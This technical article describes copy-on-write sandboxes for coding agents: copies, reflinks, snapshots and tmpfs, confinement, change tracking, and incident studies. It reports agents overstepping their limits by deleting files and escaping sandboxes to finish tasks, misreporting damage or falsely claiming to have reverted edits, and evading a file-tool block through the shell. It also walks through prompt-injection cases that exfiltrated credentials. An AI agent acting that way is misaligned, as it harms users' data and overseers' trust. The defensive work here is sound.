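# Copy-on-write sandboxes for language-model agents that run shell commands on a repository

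## What a copy-on-write sandbox is and how an agent uses one

A copy-on-write sandbox is a restricted workspace where a program can change files without altering the originals. The workspace looks like an ordinary directory, but it shares its data with the original directory and copies a file, or part of one, only when the program first writes to it. Afterwards the user reviews the changes and either copies them into the original directory or discards them. The idea predates language models. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) cites MBOX, a 2013 tool that layered a sandbox file system over a running program and ended with a step for committing the result.

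Coding agents have given the technique a new use. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. These tools usually include a shell, the command line through which a user starts programs. Shell commands can delete or leak any file the user can access. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files.

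### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so a second program, the harness, has to carry out the actions that the text specifies. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, which range from about a hundred lines to about a million. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is a loop around a single tool that runs shell commands.

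*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent that runs on the user's machine. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call specifies the shell tool, the command `cat README.md` and the directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of another call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

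The harness may ask the user for approval before it runs a call. Any command it runs has the user's privileges, because the harness is an ordinary program that the user started and its child processes inherit its privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says of the company's own agent, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

### Built-in file tools and the shell

An agent can reach the user's files in two ways, as the University of Vermont explains in its guide to Claude Code. One is through built-in tools for reading, editing and searching. These run inside the harness process, so the harness can check the file path in every call, refuse the call, or save the old version of a file before changing it.

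The shell tool passes a command string to a shell, which can start any program on the machine, and that program can start others. The harness has the command and its printed output, but no list of what happened to the files. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of one such tool, which runs the command in `/bin/sh`, kills it after 120 seconds by default, and returns the exit code and output. The tool does not track which files the command touched, and the description recommends running `git status` to find out. Claude Code's undo function has the same gap. It records edits made by Claude Code's file tools and can reverse them, but it does not record files that a shell command deleted or overwrote.

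Removing the shell would close the gap but severely limit the agent, because built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations that seldom includes running a project's test suite.

Sandboxing only the shell leaves the agent's other tools unconfined. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that Claude Code's sandboxed shell restricts only shell commands, while the file tools and MCP servers (separate programs that supply the agent with extra tools) still run directly on the host. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox similarly applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, and MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. In a copy-on-write design, if shell commands run in the working copy (the directory the agent is supposed to see and change) but the edit tool still opens paths in the original, the agent's edits change the user's real repository and its tests run against the unedited code. To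 prevent this, the harness has to either redirect its file tools to the working copy or run entirely inside the sandbox.

### Some file-system terms

Programs access the disk through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things like `open`, `write`, `rename` or `unlink` (delete) a file. The kernel can refuse any of them. One short command may make thousands of these calls, and the sequence can look unlike its result. Zhong and colleagues give an example with a directory `a` that holds files `x`, `y` and `z`. A program empties `x`, writes new text into it, deletes `y`, renames `x` to `y`, creates a directory `c`, and moves `a` into it under the name `b`. A reviewer needs only the net effect of those six calls, which is that `a` has moved to `c/b`, `y` has new contents, and `x` is gone.

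A symbolic link is a small file that holds a path, and opening the link opens whatever is at that path. Copying a directory normally copies the links in it but not their targets, so a link in the working copy can still lead to a real file outside that copy.

A hard link is a second name for a file, equivalent to the first. Writing to the file in place through either name changes the contents under both. Ordinary projects can contain both symbolic and hard links. Anthropic mentions configuration files that a dotfile manager links symbolically into a project, and dependency files that the package manager pnpm hard-links into place.

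Git, the version-control system that most repositories use, stores its history in a directory called `.git`. The files around it that the user sees and edits are the working tree. Git compares a file in that tree with its latest recorded version only if the user has told Git to track it. Git lists new files as untracked, except by default those that match a pattern in `.gitignore`, which often covers secrets and installed dependencies. A command can therefore change files and still leave `git status` clean. An agent with a shell can also overwrite or delete `.git`, because it is an ordinary directory.

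### Copy-on-write with three files

Suppose a directory holds `app.py`, `test_app.py` and `notes.txt`. An agent edits the first, reads the second and deletes the third. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* sets out the rules that AgentFS, the database company's file system for agents, follows in each case, and they give this result:

| File | Agent's action | What the agent then sees | What the sandbox stores | Original |
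|---|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py` | edits it | the new version | a full copy with the edit | unchanged |
| `test_app.py` | reads it | the original's contents | nothing | unchanged |
| `notes.txt` | deletes it | no such file | a small marker that hides it | unchanged |

AgentFS is an overlay, a file system that shows a read-only lower directory and a writable upper one as a single tree. Some file systems can get the same effect with reflinks, which are copies that share the original files' disk blocks until either side changes. A full duplicate protects the original just as well but takes more time and space. By Turso's figures, a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes takes up about 1 MB in the AgentFS layer. That figure depends on which files change, because AgentFS copies a whole file at the first write, so adding one line to a 100 MB file adds 100 MB to the layer.

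Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* shows the effect in a real repository. The user starts Claude Code inside an AgentFS session and asks it to remove `README.md`. The agent runs `rm README.md` and reports that the file is gone. `git status` in the original directory shows nothing to commit, but a second terminal that joins the session lists `README.md` as deleted.

### One session in six steps

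The examples from here on use a repository with 1,000 source files (80 MB) and 20,000 installed dependency files (400 MB). It also has a `.env` file that git does not track, which contains an API key (a password for a paid online service), and a symbolic link to a directory outside the repository. The user asks an agent to make a failing test pass.

1. The harness creates the working copy. A fresh git clone would not be enough if git ignores the dependencies, because the tests need them, so the copy has to cover all 480 MB. Unless someone excludes them, it also takes in `.env`, key included, and the link, which still leads outside.

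2. The model proposes a command and the harness runs it with the working copy as its current directory. For a request like this one Anthropic describes a typical run: the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again.

3. The harness confines that command, meaning that the operating system limits which files, network addresses and resources the process can reach. The limits have to be in force before the program's first instruction. Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's sandbox for Linux, does this by holding the new process back until its supervisor is attached. If the test suite then tries to write through the symbolic link, the kernel can refuse.

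4. The harness lists the changed files. The fix may be a single source file, but the test run has probably left a cache and some logs beside it. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, makes such a list after every command by default and shows it to the agent, which can then notice damage and go back.

5. The user reviews what remains at the end, preferably as a comparison with the original and not as the agent's own account of its work.

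6. The user writes the accepted changes back to the original or discards the working copy.

Steps two to four repeat for as long as the agent keeps calling the shell.

Tools differ most in the last step, when the changes are kept or discarded. YoloFS lets the user, but not the agent, commit or abort the changes. The user can also leave them for later. Sandlock offers the same three outcomes as policy settings. AgentFS prints the differences, and the user applies them by hand or with a script, or discards them by deleting the session's database file. With Stanford's *jai*, a lightweight Linux sandbox for agents, users move changed files out of a separate directory themselves.

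When the agent commits in the working copy, the commit normally goes into the copy's own `.git` directory and leaves the original unchanged, so committing is different from write-back. Turso's *Agentic Coding* describes a workflow without write-back, in which the agent commits inside the session and pushes a branch to the remote server, where the user opens a pull request. This is convenient, but it requires network access and a credential for the server inside the sandbox.

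### The four parts of a design

A complete design combines a copy, limits on commands, confinement, and change tracking. Plenty of existing tools leave one out.

A sandbox that confines the agent to the repository without copying it leaves the repository exposed. *Aegis OS* (2026) includes one such sandbox in its comparisons, which mounts the live repository for reading and writing, keeps `.git` read-only, and blocks three directories where users keep keys and credentials. A mistaken `rm` would still delete real source files. According to Stanford's *Security Model*, jai by default puts the home directory behind a copy-on-write layer but gives the agent direct access to the directory where the user started it. A runaway `rm -rf ~` would spare most of the home directory but destroy the project. The `-D` option removes that direct access, so a project in the home directory is copy-on-write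 too.

A copy alone doesn't confine the agent. Turso says that its overlay does not stop an agent from writing to paths outside the working directory, so AgentFS makes everything else read-only apart from a short list of exceptions. Stanford distinguishes integrity (can the process destroy or modify files it shouldn't?) from confidentiality (can it read them?), and a copy helps only with integrity. In the example repository, the agent can print `.env` from the working copy as easily as from the original. Cutting off the network for shell commands would stop a script from sending the key to a stranger, but a printed key would still go to the company that runs the model, since tool output becomes part of the next prompt. Preventing this requires keeping the key where the agent can't read it.

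Limits on commands, such as an allowlist of programs the agent may run, are the weakest protection when used alone. The same program can do harmless or harmful things depending on its arguments, and Wang and Zheng point out that hostile code can rename or reimplement a forbidden tool. Command limits are still worth having because they stop honest mistakes before the command runs. The harness described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, for example, refuses `git push` and `sudo` by default. Confinement might not stop a push if the sandbox allows connections to the git server for downloads, because the push may be able to use the same connection.

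Change tracking does not block any actions, but without it the user would have to search 21,000 files for a fix that may touch only one. It also makes selective write-back possible, so the source file can be copied to the original without the test cache. Tracking normally covers only the file system. Sandlock, for example, captures changes to files but not network traffic, so discarding a working copy does not undo a request that has already been sent.

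## Deciding what to protect against

Which of these parts deserves the most work depends on what agents do to people's files when something goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues give the most detailed account in their study of 290 public reports, which covers February 2024 to March 2026.

### The 290 reports

Most of the reports (205) are issues on GitHub. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers dropped duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

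Of the 290 reports, 158 are incidents with confirmed harm, 49 are exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 are weaknesses (flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm). The researchers read 100 reports by hand and worked out their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest. They don't say how often the agent agreed with them, so a gap of a few points between two categories is weak evidence of a real difference.

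The percentages of harm below are based on the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports that were unclear on the point in question. Agents wrongly wrote to files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm extended outside the project, to system files, personal files or credentials. One agent, while installing an MCP server, corrupted the settings file that listed all the user's servers and tokens, then deleted it. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of cases, often because the user had no backup or had not yet committed the work to git.

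If 42% of these cases reached outside the project, discarding a copy of the repository could have reversed at most 58% of them. The true share is lower because some of the remaining cases were leaks.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes, this time in all 290 reports. Many reports have more than one, so the counts overlap.

| Where the failure arose | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
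| Harness | 218 | failed guardrails (147), fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | automatic approval (80), approval prompts that told the user too little (31) |

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in text the agent reads, which it may follow as if the user had given them. It accounts for far fewer reports than plain error. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, and the shell expanded the name to the user's home directory. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the user's instructions from the prompt when it shortened a long session, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix.

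The harness figures show that users may disable a sandbox that gets in their way. In 41 reports, the sandbox interfered with the work, for example by blocking test suites or builds, and repeated offers to rerun the command outside it pushed users to switch it off. Strict file rules had a similar effect. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

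### How often it happens

These percentages describe reported incidents and don't measure how likely each kind is. People rarely file an issue about a session that went well, and they post more about a wiped drive than about an overwritten cache. A popular harness collects more complaints than an obscure one, even if the popular one is safer. Leaks are probably underrepresented because victims may never find out about them. The cases in which the affected user stayed unaware (8%) came from security researchers.

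In a larger collection, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, including 134 destructive operations, 44 leaks of secrets and 14 cases of exhausted resources. The failures make up 3.3% of the issues, but this collection has the same limit as the smaller one, because nobody knows how many tasks ran without a complaint. Both collections show that each kind of harm occurs, and in both, damage to files is more common than leaks.

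Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for prompt injections in text that the web page hides from people but an agent still receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, though the search missed instructions in plain view. Over half of the attacks targeted the automated agents that project maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run tests. A developer whose agent only reads local files is less exposed to these attacks than a maintainer whose bot reads every new issue.

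### Why approving each command fails

The usual safeguard is a prompt asking the user to approve each command. The first of its two faults is that it shows the command but not what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The developer Holloran makes the same point about `make` in *Sandboxing Coding Agents* (2026). It runs whatever the project's Makefile specifies, and the agent can edit the Makefile. Filters that match the text of a command share this fault. One Codex prompt did not even show the whole command, only the part before `&&`.

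Better approval prompts help users reject unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a full history of the agent's actions lowered it to 32.5%. Rearranging the same facts around a plain statement of the consequence lowered it to 24.2%, though that last improvement is small enough to be chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence-focused prompt and 16 with the conventional one.

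Those tasks involved email, shared documents and purchasing, where software can predict an action's effects, such as who will receive a file. A harness usually can't do that for a shell command, since the reliable way to learn what a build script changes is to run it. This is a good argument for a working copy, where the harness can run the command and then show the user the effects.

The other fault of permission prompts is fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

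Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a better result, but people who reviewed actions one at a time still approved 96 of the 238 prompts (40.3%) in which the agent was overstepping its task.

People describe their own habits more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

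Reducing the number of approval prompts moves the risk elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that every method then in commercial use either let more commands run without approval or depended on a correctly configured sandbox. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval prompts but points out that 11% still got through. He also distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection, and worries more about the latter. The distinction matters for testing because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets past the check.

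### Six threats to the example repository

The table below shows what a separate copy protects against by itself, using the repository from the previous section as the example. The agent's commands start in the working copy, but the copy doesn't stop them from opening paths outside it, using the network or filling the disk.

| Threat | Example | Effect of a copy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | `rm -rf` on a source directory | Reversible inside the copy. Does nothing for files outside it, including those behind the symbolic link |
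| Hostile dependency's build script | A package's script edits source files and the user's shell startup file | Edits to the copy are reversible. Does nothing for the startup file |
| Prompt injection | Text in a dependency's README tells the agent to send `.env` to a stranger | Does nothing against the leak. Any edits to the copy are reversible |
| Read of the `.env` key | The agent prints the file while looking for the cause of a failing test | Nothing |
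| Network call | A test uses the key to change data held by the paid service | Nothing |
| Exhausted memory or disk | A looping test writes to a log until the disk is full | Nothing while it runs. Discarding the copy frees the space its files took |

A copy prevents none of these events. At best it moves the damage onto files that the user can throw away.

A copy-on-write sandbox helps most against mistaken deletion, but symbolic links can still lead a deletion outside the copy. One report collected by Zhong and colleagues involves git worktrees, which are extra working directories attached to one repository. While removing some disposable worktrees on Windows, Claude Code followed directory links out of them and permanently deleted folders from the user's profile.

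A hostile dependency can do harm even when the model behaves well. An ordinary `npm install` can run scripts from any package it installs, with the user's privileges. Zhong and colleagues describe a build script that reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to remote servers, and alters the shell's startup file. Discarding the copy would undo neither, and the altered startup file would run the next time the user opened a terminal.

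In a prompt injection attack, the model carries out the attack itself with tools it is allowed to use. In one demonstrated case, a poisoned web page got Google's Antigravity agent to read credentials from a `.env` file. The built-in file tool would have blocked the read because `.gitignore` covered the file, so the agent used `cat`. It then sent the contents to the attacker through a browser tool.

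An agent can read `.env` without an attacker being involved. Codex opened one while exploring a project to fix a failing test, much like the task in the example. Leaving `.env` out of the copy would prevent such accidental reads, and has no downside if the tests can run without the key. But the original `.env` would still be on the disk, and a command could open it by its full path.

Network calls can do damage that never appears in any file. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up an oversized cloud database for a small development dataset. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

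Resource exhaustion is far less common in Al Hasan and Biswas's data than destructive operations or leaked secrets, but it can happen quickly. In one case listed by Zhong and colleagues, the part of Claude Code that collects task output read its own output file in a loop and wrote 696 GB in 23 minutes. A working copy makes this threat slightly worse because it uses the same disk or memory as everything else, so the operating system has to enforce a limit on the copy's size.

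### Integrity and confidentiality

The table separates integrity from confidentiality. A copy can protect integrity because a write to the copy leaves the original file unchanged, so the user can decide an hour later whether to keep the change.

Deleting the working copy does not undo a read, because the file's contents have already been copied elsewhere: into a process's memory, the harness's log, the next prompt to the model, or a request to a stranger's server. As Zhong and colleagues note, an agent that has read a secret cannot unread it, so reads have to be allowed or blocked before the command runs. If someone notices that an API key has leaked, the user can limit the damage by canceling it and creating another. There is no similar remedy for leaked source code or customer records.

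A well-behaved model is not enough to protect a secret either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to encode the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, it did not look suspicious to the model. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have protected the credentials.

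Network limits can also let data out. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, including one of Anthropic's own. A file with hidden instructions gave the agent an attacker's Anthropic key, and the agent used it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, since the upload went to an approved address. Where the task allows, keeping a credential out of the sandbox is stronger protection, because the agent then cannot leak it by any route.

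### Questions to settle before building

The designer first has to decide who or what the sandbox should distrust. Even a sandbox meant to guard only against a clumsy model needs limits that the operating system enforces, because a copy and some modest limits may not be enough. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and one of the 290 reports describes Claude Code getting past three layers of protection for the same reason.

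If the code is untrusted, the sandbox has to confine every process that a command starts, even if the command looked sensible. Untrusted data includes READMEs, issues, web pages and the repository's own configuration files, which are easy to overlook. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a cloned repository could run an attacker's command at startup. A harness that runs outside the sandbox has to treat the repository's settings as untrusted, like the repository's code.

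The user next has to decide which files matter and whether each needs protection from changes, reading or both. In the example repository, the source files mainly need protection from changes, `.env` needs protection from reading, and the directory behind the link may need both. The list should also cover the home directory, because much of the reported harm fell outside the project. Defaults may not match what users expect. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but Holloran notes that Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands read most of the machine, including SSH keys.

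It helps to write down which component enforces each rule. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public incidents with coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user kept safety rules in a subdirectory, and Claude Code loaded them only when it opened files with a particular tool. The agent edited the files through the shell instead, and a corrupted file reached version control and backups before anyone noticed.

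Finally, someone has to accept the changes. Anthropic's figures offer some support for a single review at the end. Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The difference may only mean that people disagree with plans more often than they object to commands, and approving a plan is not the same as reviewing changed files. Still, people seem to pay more attention to one decision about a whole piece of work than to the later decisions in a long series about its parts.

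Whoever decides needs a record of the changes that doesn't come from the agent. Zhong and colleagues found that, in cases where they could tell how the agent reacted to harm it had done, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an incident in which an agent edited a configuration file against the user's explicit instruction. The agent then told the user that it had reverted the edit and that git showed no changes, but the edit was still there.

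## Copying the repository to disk or memory

To judge an agent's changes, the user needs an original that did not change while the agent worked, so the working copy must not share any writable file with it. The most direct solution is to create a second directory tree, usually with an ordinary recursive copy, a git worktree or clone, a reflink copy, or a file-system snapshot.

### Ordinary copies

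`cp -R` reads every file and writes its contents somewhere else on the disk. The copy has everything the directory had, including uncommitted edits, installed dependencies and `.git`, so the project's tests usually run in it without further setup. `rsync -a` copies the same tree more slowly but, unlike `cp`, can skip paths that the harness lists.

Copying time grows with the number of bytes and the number of files, because even a tiny file takes several system calls. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a recursive copy at between 100 ms and 10 seconds. Most of this copying is unnecessary, because each step changed an average of about 0.005% of the sandbox's file data in the paper's agent runs, which would be 24 KB of the example's 480 MB.

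### Git worktrees and clones

`git worktree add` checks out one commit into a new directory, so the example repository's worktree lacks the 400 MB of dependencies, `.env`, and the user's uncommitted edits. Leaving out `.env` is desirable, but an agent without the user's latest edits may try to fix a bug the user has already fixed. The harness can carry those edits over by applying the output of `git diff --binary HEAD` in the worktree, and then copy in the untracked files that the tests need.

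A worktree is a good way to keep two tasks from overwriting each other's files, but it also stays attached to the original repository. According to Git's documentation, it has its own index and current branch pointer but shares the repository's branches and, by default, its settings. Its `.git` is a text file containing the path to the real `.git` directory. Commits the agent makes in the worktree go into the user's repository, and the agent can also delete the user's other branches. Blocking access to the real `.git` would prevent this but would also stop git from working. ai-jail, an open-source sandbox wrapper for coding agents, detects worktrees and mounts the outside git directories into the sandbox, read-only in its strictest mode.

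A Git clone has its own `.git` directory but lacks files that Git doesn't track. By default, a clone made from a local path stays connected to the original in two ways. It hard-links the stored history where possible, which `--no-hardlinks` prevents. It also records the original as the remote `origin`, so a `git push` from the clone can create branches in the user's repository. The harness should delete that remote. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a stricter arrangement for the company's agent sandboxes. A virtual machine mounts the repository read-only, the agent works on a clone inside the machine, and the user fetches the agent's commits as they would from an untrusted remote.

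### Reflink copies

A file system keeps a list of the disk blocks that hold each file's contents. A reflink creates a new file with a copy of that list, so both files point to the same blocks. When a program writes to one of them, the file system puts the new data in fresh blocks and updates only that file's list. The other file keeps its old contents, unlike with a hard link.

On Linux, btrfs and XFS support reflink copies through a call named `FICLONE`, which handles one file at a time. The common ext4 file system has no equivalent. On macOS, APFS offers `clonefile`, which also accepts a whole directory. A reflink copy contains the same files as an ordinary copy, and the time to make it depends mainly on the number of files. It takes up space only as the contents of the two trees diverge. Changing a few bytes in the middle of a 100 MB file takes up a few new blocks, whereas AgentFS would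 copy the whole file. But many editing tools save by writing a complete new file and renaming it over the old one, and then the whole file takes up new space with reflinks too.

An attempt to make a reflink can silently produce a full copy. As alexwlchan notes in *cloning with python*, `cp -c` on macOS falls back to an ordinary copy if the volume doesn't support cloning. GNU `cp` on Linux does the same by default, but `--reflink=always` makes it fail instead. A harness that relies on the space savings should use that option.

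According to Apple's *clonefile.2*, overwriting existing data in a cloned file can fail for lack of disk space, because the file shares its blocks and the new data needs new ones. The same is true of the original file. If agents fill the disk, the user may be unable to save a file in the original repository, even when the new version is no longer than the old one.

### Snapshots

A btrfs snapshot duplicates a subvolume, a part of the file system with its own tree of files. It copies the root of that tree and shares everything below, so the time it takes hardly depends on the number of files. The snapshot includes uncommitted edits and files that Git ignores. However, btrfs can snapshot only subvolumes, not ordinary directories, so the repository has to be in a subvolume. Any other subvolume nested inside that one appears in the snapshot as an empty directory.

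Reflinking can be faster than taking a snapshot when files have just been written. *Aegis OS*, which describes a runtime that gives each agent its own copy-on-write workspace, reports that a snapshot of 1,000 freshly written files took 27.9 ms, while reflinking them one by one took 15.6 ms. The files' 80 MB of data was still in memory, and the kernel had to write it to disk before taking the snapshot. A reflink only changes the block lists in memory. With 10,000 files already on disk, a snapshot took 2.1 ms. A harness that takes a snapshot right after a build would often have to wait for the kernel to write the new files to disk.

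### How the methods compare

The same paper times the usual tools on a tree of 1,000 files (78 MB). The figures are mean times in milliseconds.

| Method | APFS | btrfs | XFS | ext4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy with `cp` | 205 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
| Reflink copy with `cp` | 99 | 9.7 | 10.6 | not supported |
| `rsync -a` | 335 | 82 | 75 | 93 |
| `git worktree add` | 125 | 57 | 62 | 64 |
| `git clone --local` | 382 | 69 | 71 | 107 |
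| Aegis OS | 6.3 | 15.6 | 32.1 | 35.1 |

The Linux tests ran in a virtual machine on a Mac, and the XFS volume was a file stored on btrfs, which made the Aegis OS timings on XFS very noisy. On ext4, Aegis OS has to copy the data in full.

The large gain is on macOS, where Aegis OS clones a whole directory with one call. The System Calls Manual's *CLONEFILE(2)* says this use is "strongly discouraged" and recommends `copyfile` instead. A reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Why is using clonefile for a folder strongly discouraged?* explains that `cp` already uses `copyfile`. On Linux, Aegis OS is slower than plain `cp -R`, which reflinks by default and took 9.9 ms on btrfs, so a designer gains nothing by writing a custom cloning routine there. Speed depends heavily on the number of system calls. An early version of Aegis OS made 12 to 16 per file and took 37.4 ms on btrfs, while the version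 in the table makes seven.

These times don't carry over directly to the example repository. Aegis OS skips `.git`, `node_modules` and the build directory `target`, so its copy might lack dependencies the tests need. If copy time is proportional to the number of files, cloning all 21,000 files would take about 130 ms on APFS, and reflinking them with `cp` would take about 200 ms on btrfs. By the paper's estimate, one model response takes 500 to 2,000 ms, so for a single copy at the start of a session, any method in the table is probably fast enough, and what the copy contains and how much space it takes up matter more.

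### A copy in memory

The harness can also put the copy in a tmpfs, a file system that keeps its files in memory. Linux normally uses spare memory to cache the contents of disk files in pages, which are usually 4 KB each. When memory runs short, the kernel can drop an unmodified page of a disk file and read it again later. A tmpfs uses the same kind of pages but has no copy of them on disk to reread, so the kernel has to keep them in memory or move them to swap, the disk space it uses when memory is full. An empty tmpfs takes almost no memory, whatever its size limit, because it gets pages only as programs write to it.

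According to the Linux kernel documentation, a tmpfs can by default grow to half of the machine's physical memory, and an oversized one can deadlock the machine. When memory runs out, the kernel kills processes, but killing a process does not free the files it wrote to a tmpfs. The limit applies to each mount separately, so four mounts with default settings on an 8 GB laptop could grow to 16 GB in total. A harness should therefore set the `size` option on each mount so that the limits add up to less than the machine can spare. A copy that reaches its limit produces "no space left on device" errors, which an agent might mistake for a bug in the project, so the harness should tell the agent that the copy reached its size limit.

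By default, the system can swap the in-memory copy to disk. Swapping keeps the copy usable when memory runs short, but makes it much slower and can write the contents of a copied `.env` to the disk. The `noswap` option prevents the slowdown and the write to disk, but running programs then have only the remaining memory.

Unmounting a tmpfs or restarting the machine erases the tmpfs's contents, which makes cleanup easy but can also destroy finished work. ai-jail keeps the project directory on disk but puts the home directory and `/tmp` on tmpfs. According to its documentation, a repository that an agent clones into the home directory disappears when the session ends, and the agent can't tell from inside the sandbox that this will happen. A harness that keeps the whole working copy in memory has to save the changes before it unmounts the tmpfs.

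A reflink can't reduce the memory used by a repository copy in tmpfs, because reflinks share disk blocks and tmpfs has none. According to the Linux manual page *FICLONE(2const)*, both files must be on the same mounted file system, or the call returns the error `EXDEV`. Copying from disk into tmpfs therefore duplicates every byte. Two copies inside one tmpfs can't share pages either, because tmpfs doesn't support reflinks.

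The kernel already caches recently used disk files in memory, which reduces the speed advantage of keeping the copy there. Memory helps most with builds that write many small files or repeatedly wait for the disk to confirm a write.

### Four agents at once

If four agents work on the example repository at the same time, each with its own copy in memory, the copies take 4 × 480 MB, or 1.92 GB, before any agent has changed anything. That is almost a quarter of the memory on an 8 GB laptop. If each test run needs another 1 GB, the agents take up about 6 GB and leave 2 GB for the operating system, the editor and the browser. The machine would probably start swapping, and the tests would slow down or time out for reasons unrelated to the code.

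With reflinks, the four copies share the original's blocks. If each agent rewrites 25 source files of 80 KB, they write 4 × 25 × 80 KB, or 8 MB, of new data. The copies also need space for file records. Aegis OS measured less than 1 MB of extra disk use for a reflink copy of 1,000 files, so four copies of 21,000 files should need at most about 84 MB. The total is under 100 MB, all on disk, not counting what the tests write, which is the same with either method. For ten agents that each modify 25 files in its smaller tree, the paper calculates 19.5 MB with shared blocks and 781 MB without.

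A full copy in memory makes sense for a small repository or a machine with plenty of free memory. On ext4, four full copies still take up only 1.92 GB of disk space, which most developers can spare more easily than memory. An overlay would avoid most of the copying on any of these file systems.

### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which is no longer online. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) gives more detail about the cause and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the file count.

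According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the user's agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the live files alone as a precaution. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

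Most of the files reachable through the mirror were live project files, not copies. The mirror held 7,332 files of its own and 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary directories but lead to directories elsewhere on the disk, in this case in the live project. According to Antipov, the script left the junctions in place but deleted what it found in the directories they led to. The log recorded 55,550 deleted files, including more than six live files for every file that belonged to the mirror.

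The deletion also reached the project's `.git` directory. Git's index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer had no current copy on a remote server, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable.

The mirror was unsafe as soon as it contained junctions, because a test that wrote to a file through one of them would have changed the live project even if nothing was deleted. The worktree incident that Zhong and colleagues recorded had the same cause, which suggests that the problem recurs on Windows. Junctions are easy for a script to miss because they are not symbolic links. Python's `os.path.islink`, for example, returns false for a junction, and Python had no separate test for junctions until version 3.12.

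### Links in the copy

The harness should check every link in the finished copy before the agent runs its first command. What to do depends on where the link leads:

- A relative link to another file in the tree works correctly in the copy and can stay.
- An absolute link to a file in the tree still leads to the original. The harness should rewrite it as a relative link.
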